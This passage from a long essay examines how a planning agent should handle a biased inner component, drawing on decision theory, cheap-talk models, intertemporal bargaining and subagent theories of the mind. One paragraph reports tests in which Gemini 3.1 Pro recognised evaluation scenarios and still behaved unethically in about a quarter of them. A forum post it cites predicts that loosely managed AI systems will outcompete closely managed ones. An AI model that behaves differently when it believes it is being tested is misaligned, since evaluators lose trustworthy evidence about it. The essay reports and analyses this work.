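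On this view, sending a colleague to every meeting has a less obvious drawback, which is that the agent's trust in its own resolutions stays low. The agent could practise declining at a few meetings where little is at stake. But if the client's presence triggers something like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, self-trust will not affect what the agent does in the meeting, and practising will only add to the losses.

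Complete self-trust is also a problem, because someone who is certain they will do a task tomorrow can feel safe leaving it today. If they reason like this every day, they never do it. Demski thinks losing steam can help, because people who know their motivation is limited have a reason to use it now. *Steam* is an informal essay, and there isn't yet a mathematical model of these suggestions for working out how much self-trust is best.

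### Predictions that work as plans

Both FixDT and active inference treat an intention as a kind of prediction. Yudkowsky rejected this in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a December 2025 post about how he stays sane although he expects AI to end the world. In the same post, he describes a mental technique that looks very similar. To get out of bed, for example, he turns his attention to the place in his mind where his next movement is stored, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it take effect a few seconds later. He says he seldom does this.

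The image feels like a prediction, but Yudkowsky calls it a "pseudo-prediction" because its role in the brain is to control movement. Past experience partly shapes it, and unless the person changes it, it may be an image of staying in bed. He thinks a person can replace it without self-deception, just as they can change any other plan. But trying to believe that one is more likely to get up than one's record suggests would break what he calls the firewall between factual questions and the benefits of believing something. Yudkowsky also decides to stay sane in this way, by not storing an expectation that bad news will make him break down.

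He accepts that some people make things happen by convincing themselves that belief will make those things true. He says the belief overwrites the controlling image, and he thinks these people could change the image directly. In his view, proponents of active inference mistake a quirk of the human brain for a deep law. Evolution reused some of the brain's prediction machinery to send control signals, but the chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning completely separate and played very well.

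A commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that choose among a few options, but not about agents whose plans have many parts. Someone writing a blog post, for example, has to decide who it is for, which ideas to include and how to open. The right audience depends on which ideas the post will include, so the writer has to predict the ideas while choosing the audience. Later, the writer may choose the ideas while predicting the audience. The commenter thought any intelligent system might need to switch between deciding and predicting in this way, because it cannot work out its whole plan at once and becomes harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent.

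These positions are largely compatible. The writer uses a forecast of one choice while making another, and can still keep the forecast separate from the decision it is about. Deep Blue shows that a system can plan well without mixing forecasts with decisions, but it chose from a short list of legal moves at every turn, and the commenter had already conceded cases of that kind.

Yudkowsky's distinction is useful to the agent in the client's room. "I am going to sign" may be a pseudo-prediction. If so, the planner can replace it with an image of handing the contract back unsigned. "The project will succeed" is a claim about the world, and no image in the agent's mind will change what happens to the original project. The planner can also keep its forecast of 0.8 for signing until it has records of how often the technique works. Few people may be able to use the technique. Yudkowsky doubts that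 others can reproduce his methods, and his evidence is his own introspection.

### Language models as self-predictors

A 2026 proposal applies the idea of action as prediction to large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to the proposal, a model produces whatever output best fits its picture of the situation, without a utility function. This output becomes an action once software connects it to tools or people. Training a model to work with people also rewards it for predicting what they expect of it, which requires it to represent itself.

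The proposal defines an action as a belief that is more likely to be true if the system holds it. If a system learns that its arm takes a glass of water whenever it believes "I grab that glass", then this belief is an action. "I will be hydrated" also fits this definition, but it is a result of an action. To exclude such results, the proposal restricts actions to a minimal set of statements about the system's own beliefs through which it affects the world via its actuator, the part that carries out its outputs. A goal is something the system predicts will happen only if it acts. Being hydrated is a goal, but the sunrise isn't, because it would happen anyway.

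The main evidence comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, and it still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases in which it thought it was being evaluated. It avoided the bad behaviour when it took the scenario for a trap, but when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, it might treat the bad behaviour as expected. The proposal's explanation is that the model continued each scenario in the way that fitted it best. However, a system with ordinary goals could behave the same way if it concluded that nobody would be harmed in a simulation, so these results do not show that the model lacks goals.

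The definition of an action also depends on what the system thinks its beliefs bring about. It therefore has the same weakness as Herrmann's test for control, since a wishful agent could count the way a coin lands as one of its actions.

The proposal does not yet have a full mathematical model. It leaves open how a system made of several smaller predictors should combine them when each is also predicting the others. Its definition of a goal also does not cover long-term ambitions. Someone who will one day win an Olympic medal probably thinks it unlikely at first, so they do not yet predict winning. One suggestion in the proposal is to treat such an ambition as a bias towards "I will win a medal" that is strong enough that other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to it.

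That suggestion gives the wishful component a much larger role than it has in FixDT. With the three partners, certainty of success and certainty of failure are both self-confirming, and FixDT uses the agent's utility function to choose between them. A system that only predicts has no utility function, so it would need a bias of this kind to end up certain of success.

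## How to act towards the component: correct, ignore or bargain

A planner that knows what to treat as fixed still has to choose how to respond to the conviction that the project will succeed. It can correct for the conviction, ignore it, or try to bargain with whatever produces it. Correction is the simplest response when the planner knows the rule the bias follows.

### Undoing the tilt

A planner that still has the figure of 0.3 can use it. It needs to correct the conviction only when it has nothing else to go on, for instance because the report is at the office and the client wants an answer tonight. Suppose the agent feels 68 per cent sure of success, and knows that with this much at stake its wishes multiply the odds it assigns to success by 4.95. A probability of 0.68 means odds of 2.12. Dividing by 4.95 gives odds of 0.43, or a probability of 0.3, so the agent should decline. Subtracting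 a fixed amount from the probability would not work, because the amount the bias adds to the probability depends on the evidence.

A rough estimate of the factor is often good enough. If the agent divides odds of 2.12 by anything above about 3.5, it gets a probability below 0.375 and declines. If the evidence supported a probability of 0.5, the agent would feel 83 per cent sure and ought to accept. It would do so if it divided its odds by less than about 8.3. Any factor between 3.5 and 8.3 therefore leads to the right decision in both cases.

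The planner can estimate the factor more safely by counting how many past projects that felt 68 per cent sure succeeded than by using the stakes. The tilt formula suggests using the stakes, but they made little difference in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. The count should include projects the agent declined, though it will know their results only if someone else took them on.

Correction also has to match the stage at which the bias acts. If the component biases the reading of each new report, it multiplies the odds by 4.95 each time, so after two reports an agent that should assign a probability of 0.3 assigns 0.91. Dividing the odds by 4.95 once lowers this only to 0.68. If confidence itself improves the chance of success, as with the three partners, removing the bias may also remove that gain.

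### The conviction as a witness

Often the planner doesn't know the rule but does know the component's record. It can then treat the conviction as it would the testimony of a witness who is usually optimistic. Suppose the agent has felt certain before 90 per cent of its successes and 80 per cent of its failures. By Bayes' rule,

P(success given certainty) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

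The feeling raises the probability by less than 0.03, and the agent should still decline. The feeling's absence is rarer but stronger evidence, because it lowers the probability by much more, to 0.03 / 0.17, or about 0.18.

These rates should come from projects with similar evidence. If the agent feels certain because it read an encouraging report that already went into the figure of 0.3, treating the feeling as separate evidence would count the report twice.

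With this record, listening can change the decision only if the probability of success given the evidence is between about 0.35 and 0.55. Below that range the agent declines even when it feels certain, and above it the agent accepts even when it doesn't. Listening is most valuable at the break-even probability of 0.375. There, an agent that accepts only when it feels certain gains 0.3375 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 3.75 on average, while one that accepts or declines without listening gains 0 on average.

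Ignoring the conviction is the better policy when the harm from listening outweighs this gain. The harm may be a sleepless night, or the risk that the planner gives way to a feeling it meant only to examine. Suppose one project in ten is at the break-even point and the other nine are like the original project. If listening gives the planner a 5% chance of giving way on each of those nine, the expected loss over the ten projects is 9 × 0.05 × 12 = 5.4, which is more than the 3.75 gained by listening. If it can, the planner should consult the feeling in close cases and ignore it in the rest.

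### When the component adjusts

Both methods assume that the component behaves the same way whatever the planner does with its output. This is true of a subprocess, but a subagent that wants projects accepted can exaggerate more if the planner discounts its output. Economists have studied the same problem between advisers and the people they advise.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. Economists call such messages cheap talk when sending a false one carries no extra penalty. In a standard version of the model, the quality of a project is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The planner, who is the receiver, wants to take a share equal to t. The subagent, who is the sender, knows t but wants the planner to take a share of t + 0.1.

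If the planner believed what it heard, the subagent would report t + 0.1. If the planner then subtracted 0.1, the subagent would add 0.2, and a further correction would lead to a further exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here there can be at most two ranges, with the boundary at 0.3:

| Quality of the project | Report | Share the planner takes |
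|---|---|---:|
| Below 0.3 | "Poor" | 0.15 |
| Above 0.3 | "Good" | 0.65 |

Each share is the average quality within its range. At the boundary the subagent wants a share of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.05 there could be three ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the reports would carry no information. The planner's estimates are still right on average, but they lose detail that no correction can recover.

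A subagent that wants every project accepted, however bad, is even worse. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, point out that an expert who always prefers a higher estimate cannot give informative reports about a single quantity, because the expert would always send whichever message led to the higher estimate. If the planner began to accept close projects whenever it felt certain, such a subagent would make it feel certain before every one of them. The rates of 90 and 80 per cent would both rise to 100, and the subagent's record would become worthless as soon as the planner relied on it.

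Chakraborty and Harbaugh's main result offers a way around this. An expert with a known bias can still be informative about several things at once, because praising one can mean giving up praise of another. If the agent has decided to accept exactly one of two offers, a subagent that wants both equally has nothing to gain by misreporting which is better. If the subagent favours one, the planner has to give less weight to its praise of that offer, but still learns something as long as it knows how strong the preference is. The planner is therefore safer asking "Which of these feels more likely to work?" than "Will this work?"

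Exaggeration may also be penalized. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that rises with the distance between the report and the truth. Nearly all senders still exaggerate, because the receiver expects it and would underrate an honest sender. The receiver can infer low values exactly, but senders with high values cluster at the top of the scale. If a subagent faced such a penalty, a mild feeling of confidence would be informative, but the planner could not tell a good project from an excellent one when both produced complete certainty. The larger the penalty, the closer the reports come to the truth. One of Kartik's examples is the random tax audit. The planner could similarly check some of its convictions against the results and trust them less after each large error, though this would deter only a subagent that cared about being trusted later.

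### Treaties between successive selves

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several kinds of bargain within a person. The best developed is the work of George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies addiction. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, starts from experiments in which people and animals discount delayed rewards according to a hyperbola:

present value = value / (1 + k × delay),

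where k measures impatience. Suppose signing for the project brings an immediate pleasure of 10 and a loss of 22 thirty days later, and k is 0.05 per day. In the client's room the loss feels like 22 / 2.5 = 8.8, so signing seems worth +1.2. More than five days before the meeting, the agent would rather decline.

Now suppose there is a similar meeting every thirty days. Seen from today, signing at the next meeting is worth 10 / 2.5 − 22 / 4 = −1.5, and signing at all of the next four is worth about −5.5. An agent that considers only today's meeting will sign. But if it thinks that signing today would raise its chance of signing at those four meetings by more than about 22 percentage points, the expected loss is larger than today's gain, so it declines.

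Ainslie calls this process intertemporal bargaining, and thinks it accounts for much of what people call willpower. A person's successive selves play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. Each self treats its own choice as a test case for what later selves will do. This resembles Demski's idea of willpower as self-trust, but Ainslie says more about how the process fails. A person trying to stay sober can look for a reason why today doesn't count, such as a birthday. If the excuse is convincing, they can drink without losing confidence in their sobriety. If it isn't, a single lapse can end the cooperation between selves. In one study Ainslie cites, alcoholic volunteers felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, but the alcohol itself did not cause craving.

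The direct evidence is limited. In two experiments, people more often chose larger, later rewards when the experimenters pointed out that the current choice might predict future ones. The effect was larger when the first choice bound them for the whole series. Ainslie considers the brain-imaging evidence far from definitive.

Some people have broken so many resolutions that no new one is believable. Ainslie compares this to bankruptcy. If an agent expects to sign at the next four meetings whatever it does today, it has nothing to protect by declining. Ainslie interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart the bargaining when very little trust is left.

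*Two Coordination Styles*, a forum post on Ainslie's theory, describes two problems with treaties of this kind. The rules have to be simple, because selves that want different things will exploit any vagueness. The person must also be prepared for things to go badly after a lapse, because a quick and painless recovery would remove the threat that enforces the treaty. Some people punish themselves to strengthen the threat.

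Ainslie's method also depends on the agent recognizing the temptation. A wishful agent thinks accepting the project is worth +49, so five such projects look worth +245, and considering them together only strengthens the case for signing. The planner has to put the true figure of −12 into the calculation before the bargain can help.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a simpler idea, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan it judges best and then carries it out, even if by then it would prefer to do something else. Suppose, as in the economists' example of present bias, that the agent counts everything in the future at 40 per cent. Staying away from the meeting would later lose it 5 in goodwill. Its two selves then value the possible outcomes as follows:

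| Outcome | The evening before | In the client's room |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attend and decline | 0 | 0 |
| Stay away | −2 | −2 |
| Attend and sign | −4.8 | +1.2 |

A sophisticated agent, in the economists' sense, stays away because it foresees that it would sign if it attended. A resolute agent attends and declines, which both selves prefer to staying away.

Thoma (2016), in *Negotiating with myself*, doubts that the later self has any reason to keep its side of the bargain. In Thoma's example, someone resolves to work in the evenings during a conference in a beautiful city, but once they arrive, a cocktail on the beach seems the better choice. If the earlier self is like another person, the later self never agreed to anything, just as someone whose neighbour harvests their field while they sleep hasn't agreed to return the favour and doesn't owe it. If the two selves are one person, that person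 has changed their mind, which usually entitles them to change their plans.

A 1984 Partisan Review article on the economist Thomas Schelling makes the related point that selves who exist only one after another cannot talk to each other.

Thoma's objection is strong when the person's values have changed, but weaker when an agent's beliefs have been distorted. In the client's room, the agent with the project has learned nothing new about the project, and it knows that the client's presence makes it overconfident. It can keep to the plan it made in the evening because its judgement was more accurate then, not because it owes its earlier self anything. But resolve doesn't help in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, where even a resolute agent would attend and sign.

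In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold tries to do without an agreement between the selves, and compares giving up smoking to reducing pollution. Each momentary self would like the person to be a non-smoker, but it bears all the discomfort of refusing today's cigarette, while later selves get most of the benefit. Every self therefore prefers to smoke now and have the others abstain. David Hume described a similar case with two farmers. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the one whose corn ripens later would have to help first and does not expect the favour to be returned, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

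Caring about later selves may not be enough to solve this. If each self still gives itself extra weight, it will usually still defect. If it weighs all the selves equally, the game may have two stable outcomes, one better for everyone than the other, and standard game theory gives the players no basis for choosing the better one. Gold proposes that the selves reason as members of a team. Each self asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the person over time, and does its part, whereas a self that asks "What should I do now?" concludes that it should smoke. People seem able to reason this way with strangers, since 40 to 50 per cent typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money.

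Team reasoning explains how declining could be rational in the client's room, but something still has to make the agent ask the collective question there. If the agent asks it with probability q and otherwise signs, it loses 12 × (1 − q) on average by attending and 5 by staying away, so it should attend only if q is above about 0.58. A component that runs by a fixed rule cannot join the team, so the team's members have to choose the best plan given what the component will do.

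### Protectors and trust

The parts in these proposals are stages of one person's life, but other writers divide the person into parts that exist at the same time. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a planning subagent that looks for the best action, and protectors that override it when its plan resembles something that once ended badly. In Sotala's example, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that fails, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

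On this account, Eric can't change by deciding to, because the protectors can overrule the decision. Forcing one of them to stop would bring back the danger it guards against. Sotala recommends going back to the memories that created the protector. If Eric finds that disagreement no longer leads to punishment, the protector can relax. Similarly, the agent's conviction about the project might protect the agent from an old fear of being useless. Repeating the figure of 0.3 would not address that fear, but finding another source of reassurance might.

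The forum comment *Can I refer to “conflicting motor programs” as “conflicting subagents” instead?* argues that inner agents are an unnecessary hypothesis, because it is enough to suppose that several programs are active at once and that consciousness helps to manage the conflict. People who believe in inner agents tend to treat parts of themselves as enemies, see themselves as victims, or waste effort on negotiation. Eric's recovery does not settle the dispute, because a learned fear can fade when the feared event stops happening, whether or not there is an inner protector that understands why.

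Richard Ngo argues for trust between parts in *Trust develops gradually via making bids and setting boundaries* (2023). Ngo sees trust as the opposite of coercion. You trust another agent when you let it act as it wishes because you believe it will take your interests into account. People build trust by making many small requests, which Ngo calls bids, and by refusing requests they would resent having granted. Trust that rests on never refusing is fragile, because the first refusal is a disaster. Parts of a person that are used to being overruled may need proof that requires a real sacrifice before they believe this has changed, such as a day off on which the person doesn't work even when something urgent comes up. Ngo thinks people who keep to such limits a few times can often do more of what they originally refused, because they trust themselves to stop.

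*Two Coordination Styles* calls a similar approach "fusion" and finds it puzzling that people who use it seem to get more done, even though they seem to weigh each case on its merits without fixed rules or threats. The post suggests that parts of one mind can come to trust one another because they are together for life. They may also realise that if one bends the rules today, the others will do the same tomorrow. Like Ngo's essay, the post supports these suggestions with personal impressions.

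In the project example, a trusting planner might let the component get its way on something small now and then. Suppose that before each large meeting the agent accepts a project a tenth of the size with the same chance of success, at an average loss of 1.2. If the component is a subagent, and this satisfies it enough to lower the chance of signing the large contract by more than 10 percentage points, the planner gains, because each point is worth 0.12. If the component is a subprocess that learns by reinforcement, accepting the small projects may strengthen the habit of accepting, in which case the planner loses on both projects.

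Bargaining requires a component that can keep a bargain, and the tilt described by Caplin and Leahy or by Mayraz cannot, because it does not respond to promises. Ngo compares building self-trust to taming a wild animal, which is more accurate than talk of agreements. An animal can grow calmer with gentle treatment without having agreed to anything, so patience may help even with a subprocess. The planner should then judge the treatment by whether the component changes, rather than expect it to keep a promise.

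### Power and management among the parts

Two forum posts from 2026 discuss how parts come to control one another. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* treats preferences as subagents that are dormant most of the time and compete for attention when something threatens them. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good son and brother. The two preferences rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses makes him feel guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his mind until he makes amends, perhaps by donating to an animal charity or being warmer towards his family.

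The post interprets the guilt as a bid for power, but it only lists theories that might supply a formal model. The guilt might equally be an ordinary feeling that follows from breaking a principle. A commenter adds a reason to expect far-sighted parts to win. The morning after a party, someone's wish to be productive gives them a reason to prevent future drinking, whereas their wish to drink is too focused on the present to give them a reason to defend that wish. The commenter admits that many people keep drinking for years, and suggests that the short-sighted motive is hard to suppress completely and can become part of a person's identity.

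The other post distinguishes managed from unmanaged subagents. Someone who wants caffeine may set up a subagent to fetch coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and they settle for tea, the subagent should give up, so the mind manages it through limits on what it may consider, penalties and an off switch. The alternative is to rely on parts that already value honesty and cooperation and don't need this control. The post argues that close management weakens a part, because blocking a few unwanted thoughts also blocks many useful ones. It also predicts that loosely managed AI systems will outcompete closely managed ones.

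These claims rest on the author's observations, not on an experiment or model. One commenter with a background in computational neuroscience objected that a human brain can do only one piece of strategic planning at a time, so its goals compete but don't use strategy against one another. Another commenter replied that they had felt an urge to buy a pizza very quickly, before noticing what it would cost. That urge could be strategic on a small scale, or just an impulse that happens to work better when it is fast.

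The planner's main difficulty is that this kind of trust depends on choosing parts or people with the right values, as a designer or an employer can. The planner did not choose its component and cannot replace it, so it has to work with whatever values the component has, if any.

### Which side should yield

So far the planner has been right and the component wrong, but sometimes the component is right. Emily's restlessness, for example, was better evidence about her doctorate than her considered judgement. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks when an agent should give up a conclusion that it judges to be unjustified. Agolli calls an agent epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. An agent that feels certain of success while reciting the figure of 0.3 is in much the same state.

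Philosophers disagree about what such an agent should do. Some hold that a credible warning about the agent's reasoning removes the justification for its conclusion, even if the warning is mistaken. Others hold that the agent should give up the mistaken judgement about its reasoning, and still others that it can be justified in holding both the conclusion and the judgement. A more practical argument for giving up the conclusion is that warnings are usually right, so someone who can't tell which ones are misleading does best to heed them all. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio adds that people normally can't tell, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

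Agolli replies that an AI system might be able to. In the paper's main example, an AI agent inspects some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that such investigations are usually defective but does not identify any error. The part of the agent that checks its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

Agolli then imagines 1,000 such warnings, of which 900 are accurate and 100 misleading. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving a conclusion up scores 0. An agent that always gives way scores 0, and one that never does scores −800. Now suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep can use an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps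 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, and scores 50.

The self-check has no access to this signal. It relies on a cue of its own, such as the result of a rough test, and approves a conclusion only when the cue is present. The cases divide as follows:

| Internal signal | Self-check's cue | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 |
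| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 |

The self-check approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 unsound ones, so it is right in 920 cases out of 1,000. But a veto would change the outcome only in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-check rejects. The self-check is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases, so giving it a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

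The agent mostly keeps sound conclusions, so the ones it keeps after its self-check rejects them include a large share of the self-check's mistakes. The self-check's high overall success rate therefore doesn't show that it should prevail when the two disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show that the agent should prevail either. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent insists that an invoice was paid twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-check correctly rejects the conclusion, so giving the self-check a veto would help.

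Rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and self-checks agree would not solve the problem either, because the self-check could learn to approve everything. Agolli proposes that a self-check should always be able to prompt further scrutiny, but should be able to force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves results when the two disagree. In the example, the agent does best if it reports the 39 undisputed conclusions at once and keeps the 101 disputed ones, verifying them before it reports them.

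The numbers are invented, and Agolli uses them only to show that such an agent is possible. The evidence from real systems is suggestive. A 2025 study by Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a classifier using a language model's internal states could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model could when asked, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The study did not test whether the reasoning behind the answers was sound. No study has yet shown that a model has a signal of sound reasoning that affects what it keeps after a credible warning but that its self-check cannot detect.

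Agolli's comparison also gives a rule for the agent with the project. Suppose a share π of the conclusions the agent is warned about are sound, and keeping a sound one gains v while keeping an unsound one loses w. The agent should then follow its signal when the signal is more than (1 − π)w / (πv) times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. In Agolli's example this threshold is 9 and the signal is 19 times as common, so the agent is right to resist the warning. For the project the threshold is 0.7 × 60 / (0.3 × 100) = 1.4, the same as the figure from Bayes' rule at the start. The agent's feeling of certainty is only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as common before successes as before failures, so the agent should not follow it.

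Even so, the feeling of certainty can help the agent decide whether to investigate further. Suppose the agent could pay 25 for a study that would reveal without error whether the project will succeed. The study is worth 100 times the probability of success, because the agent would accept the project after good news and decline it otherwise. When the agent feels certain, the study is worth about 33, so the agent should commission it. When the agent doesn't feel certain, the study is worth only about 18, so the agent should decline the project without commissioning the study. This policy gains 6.25 on average, compared with 5 for commissioning the study every time.
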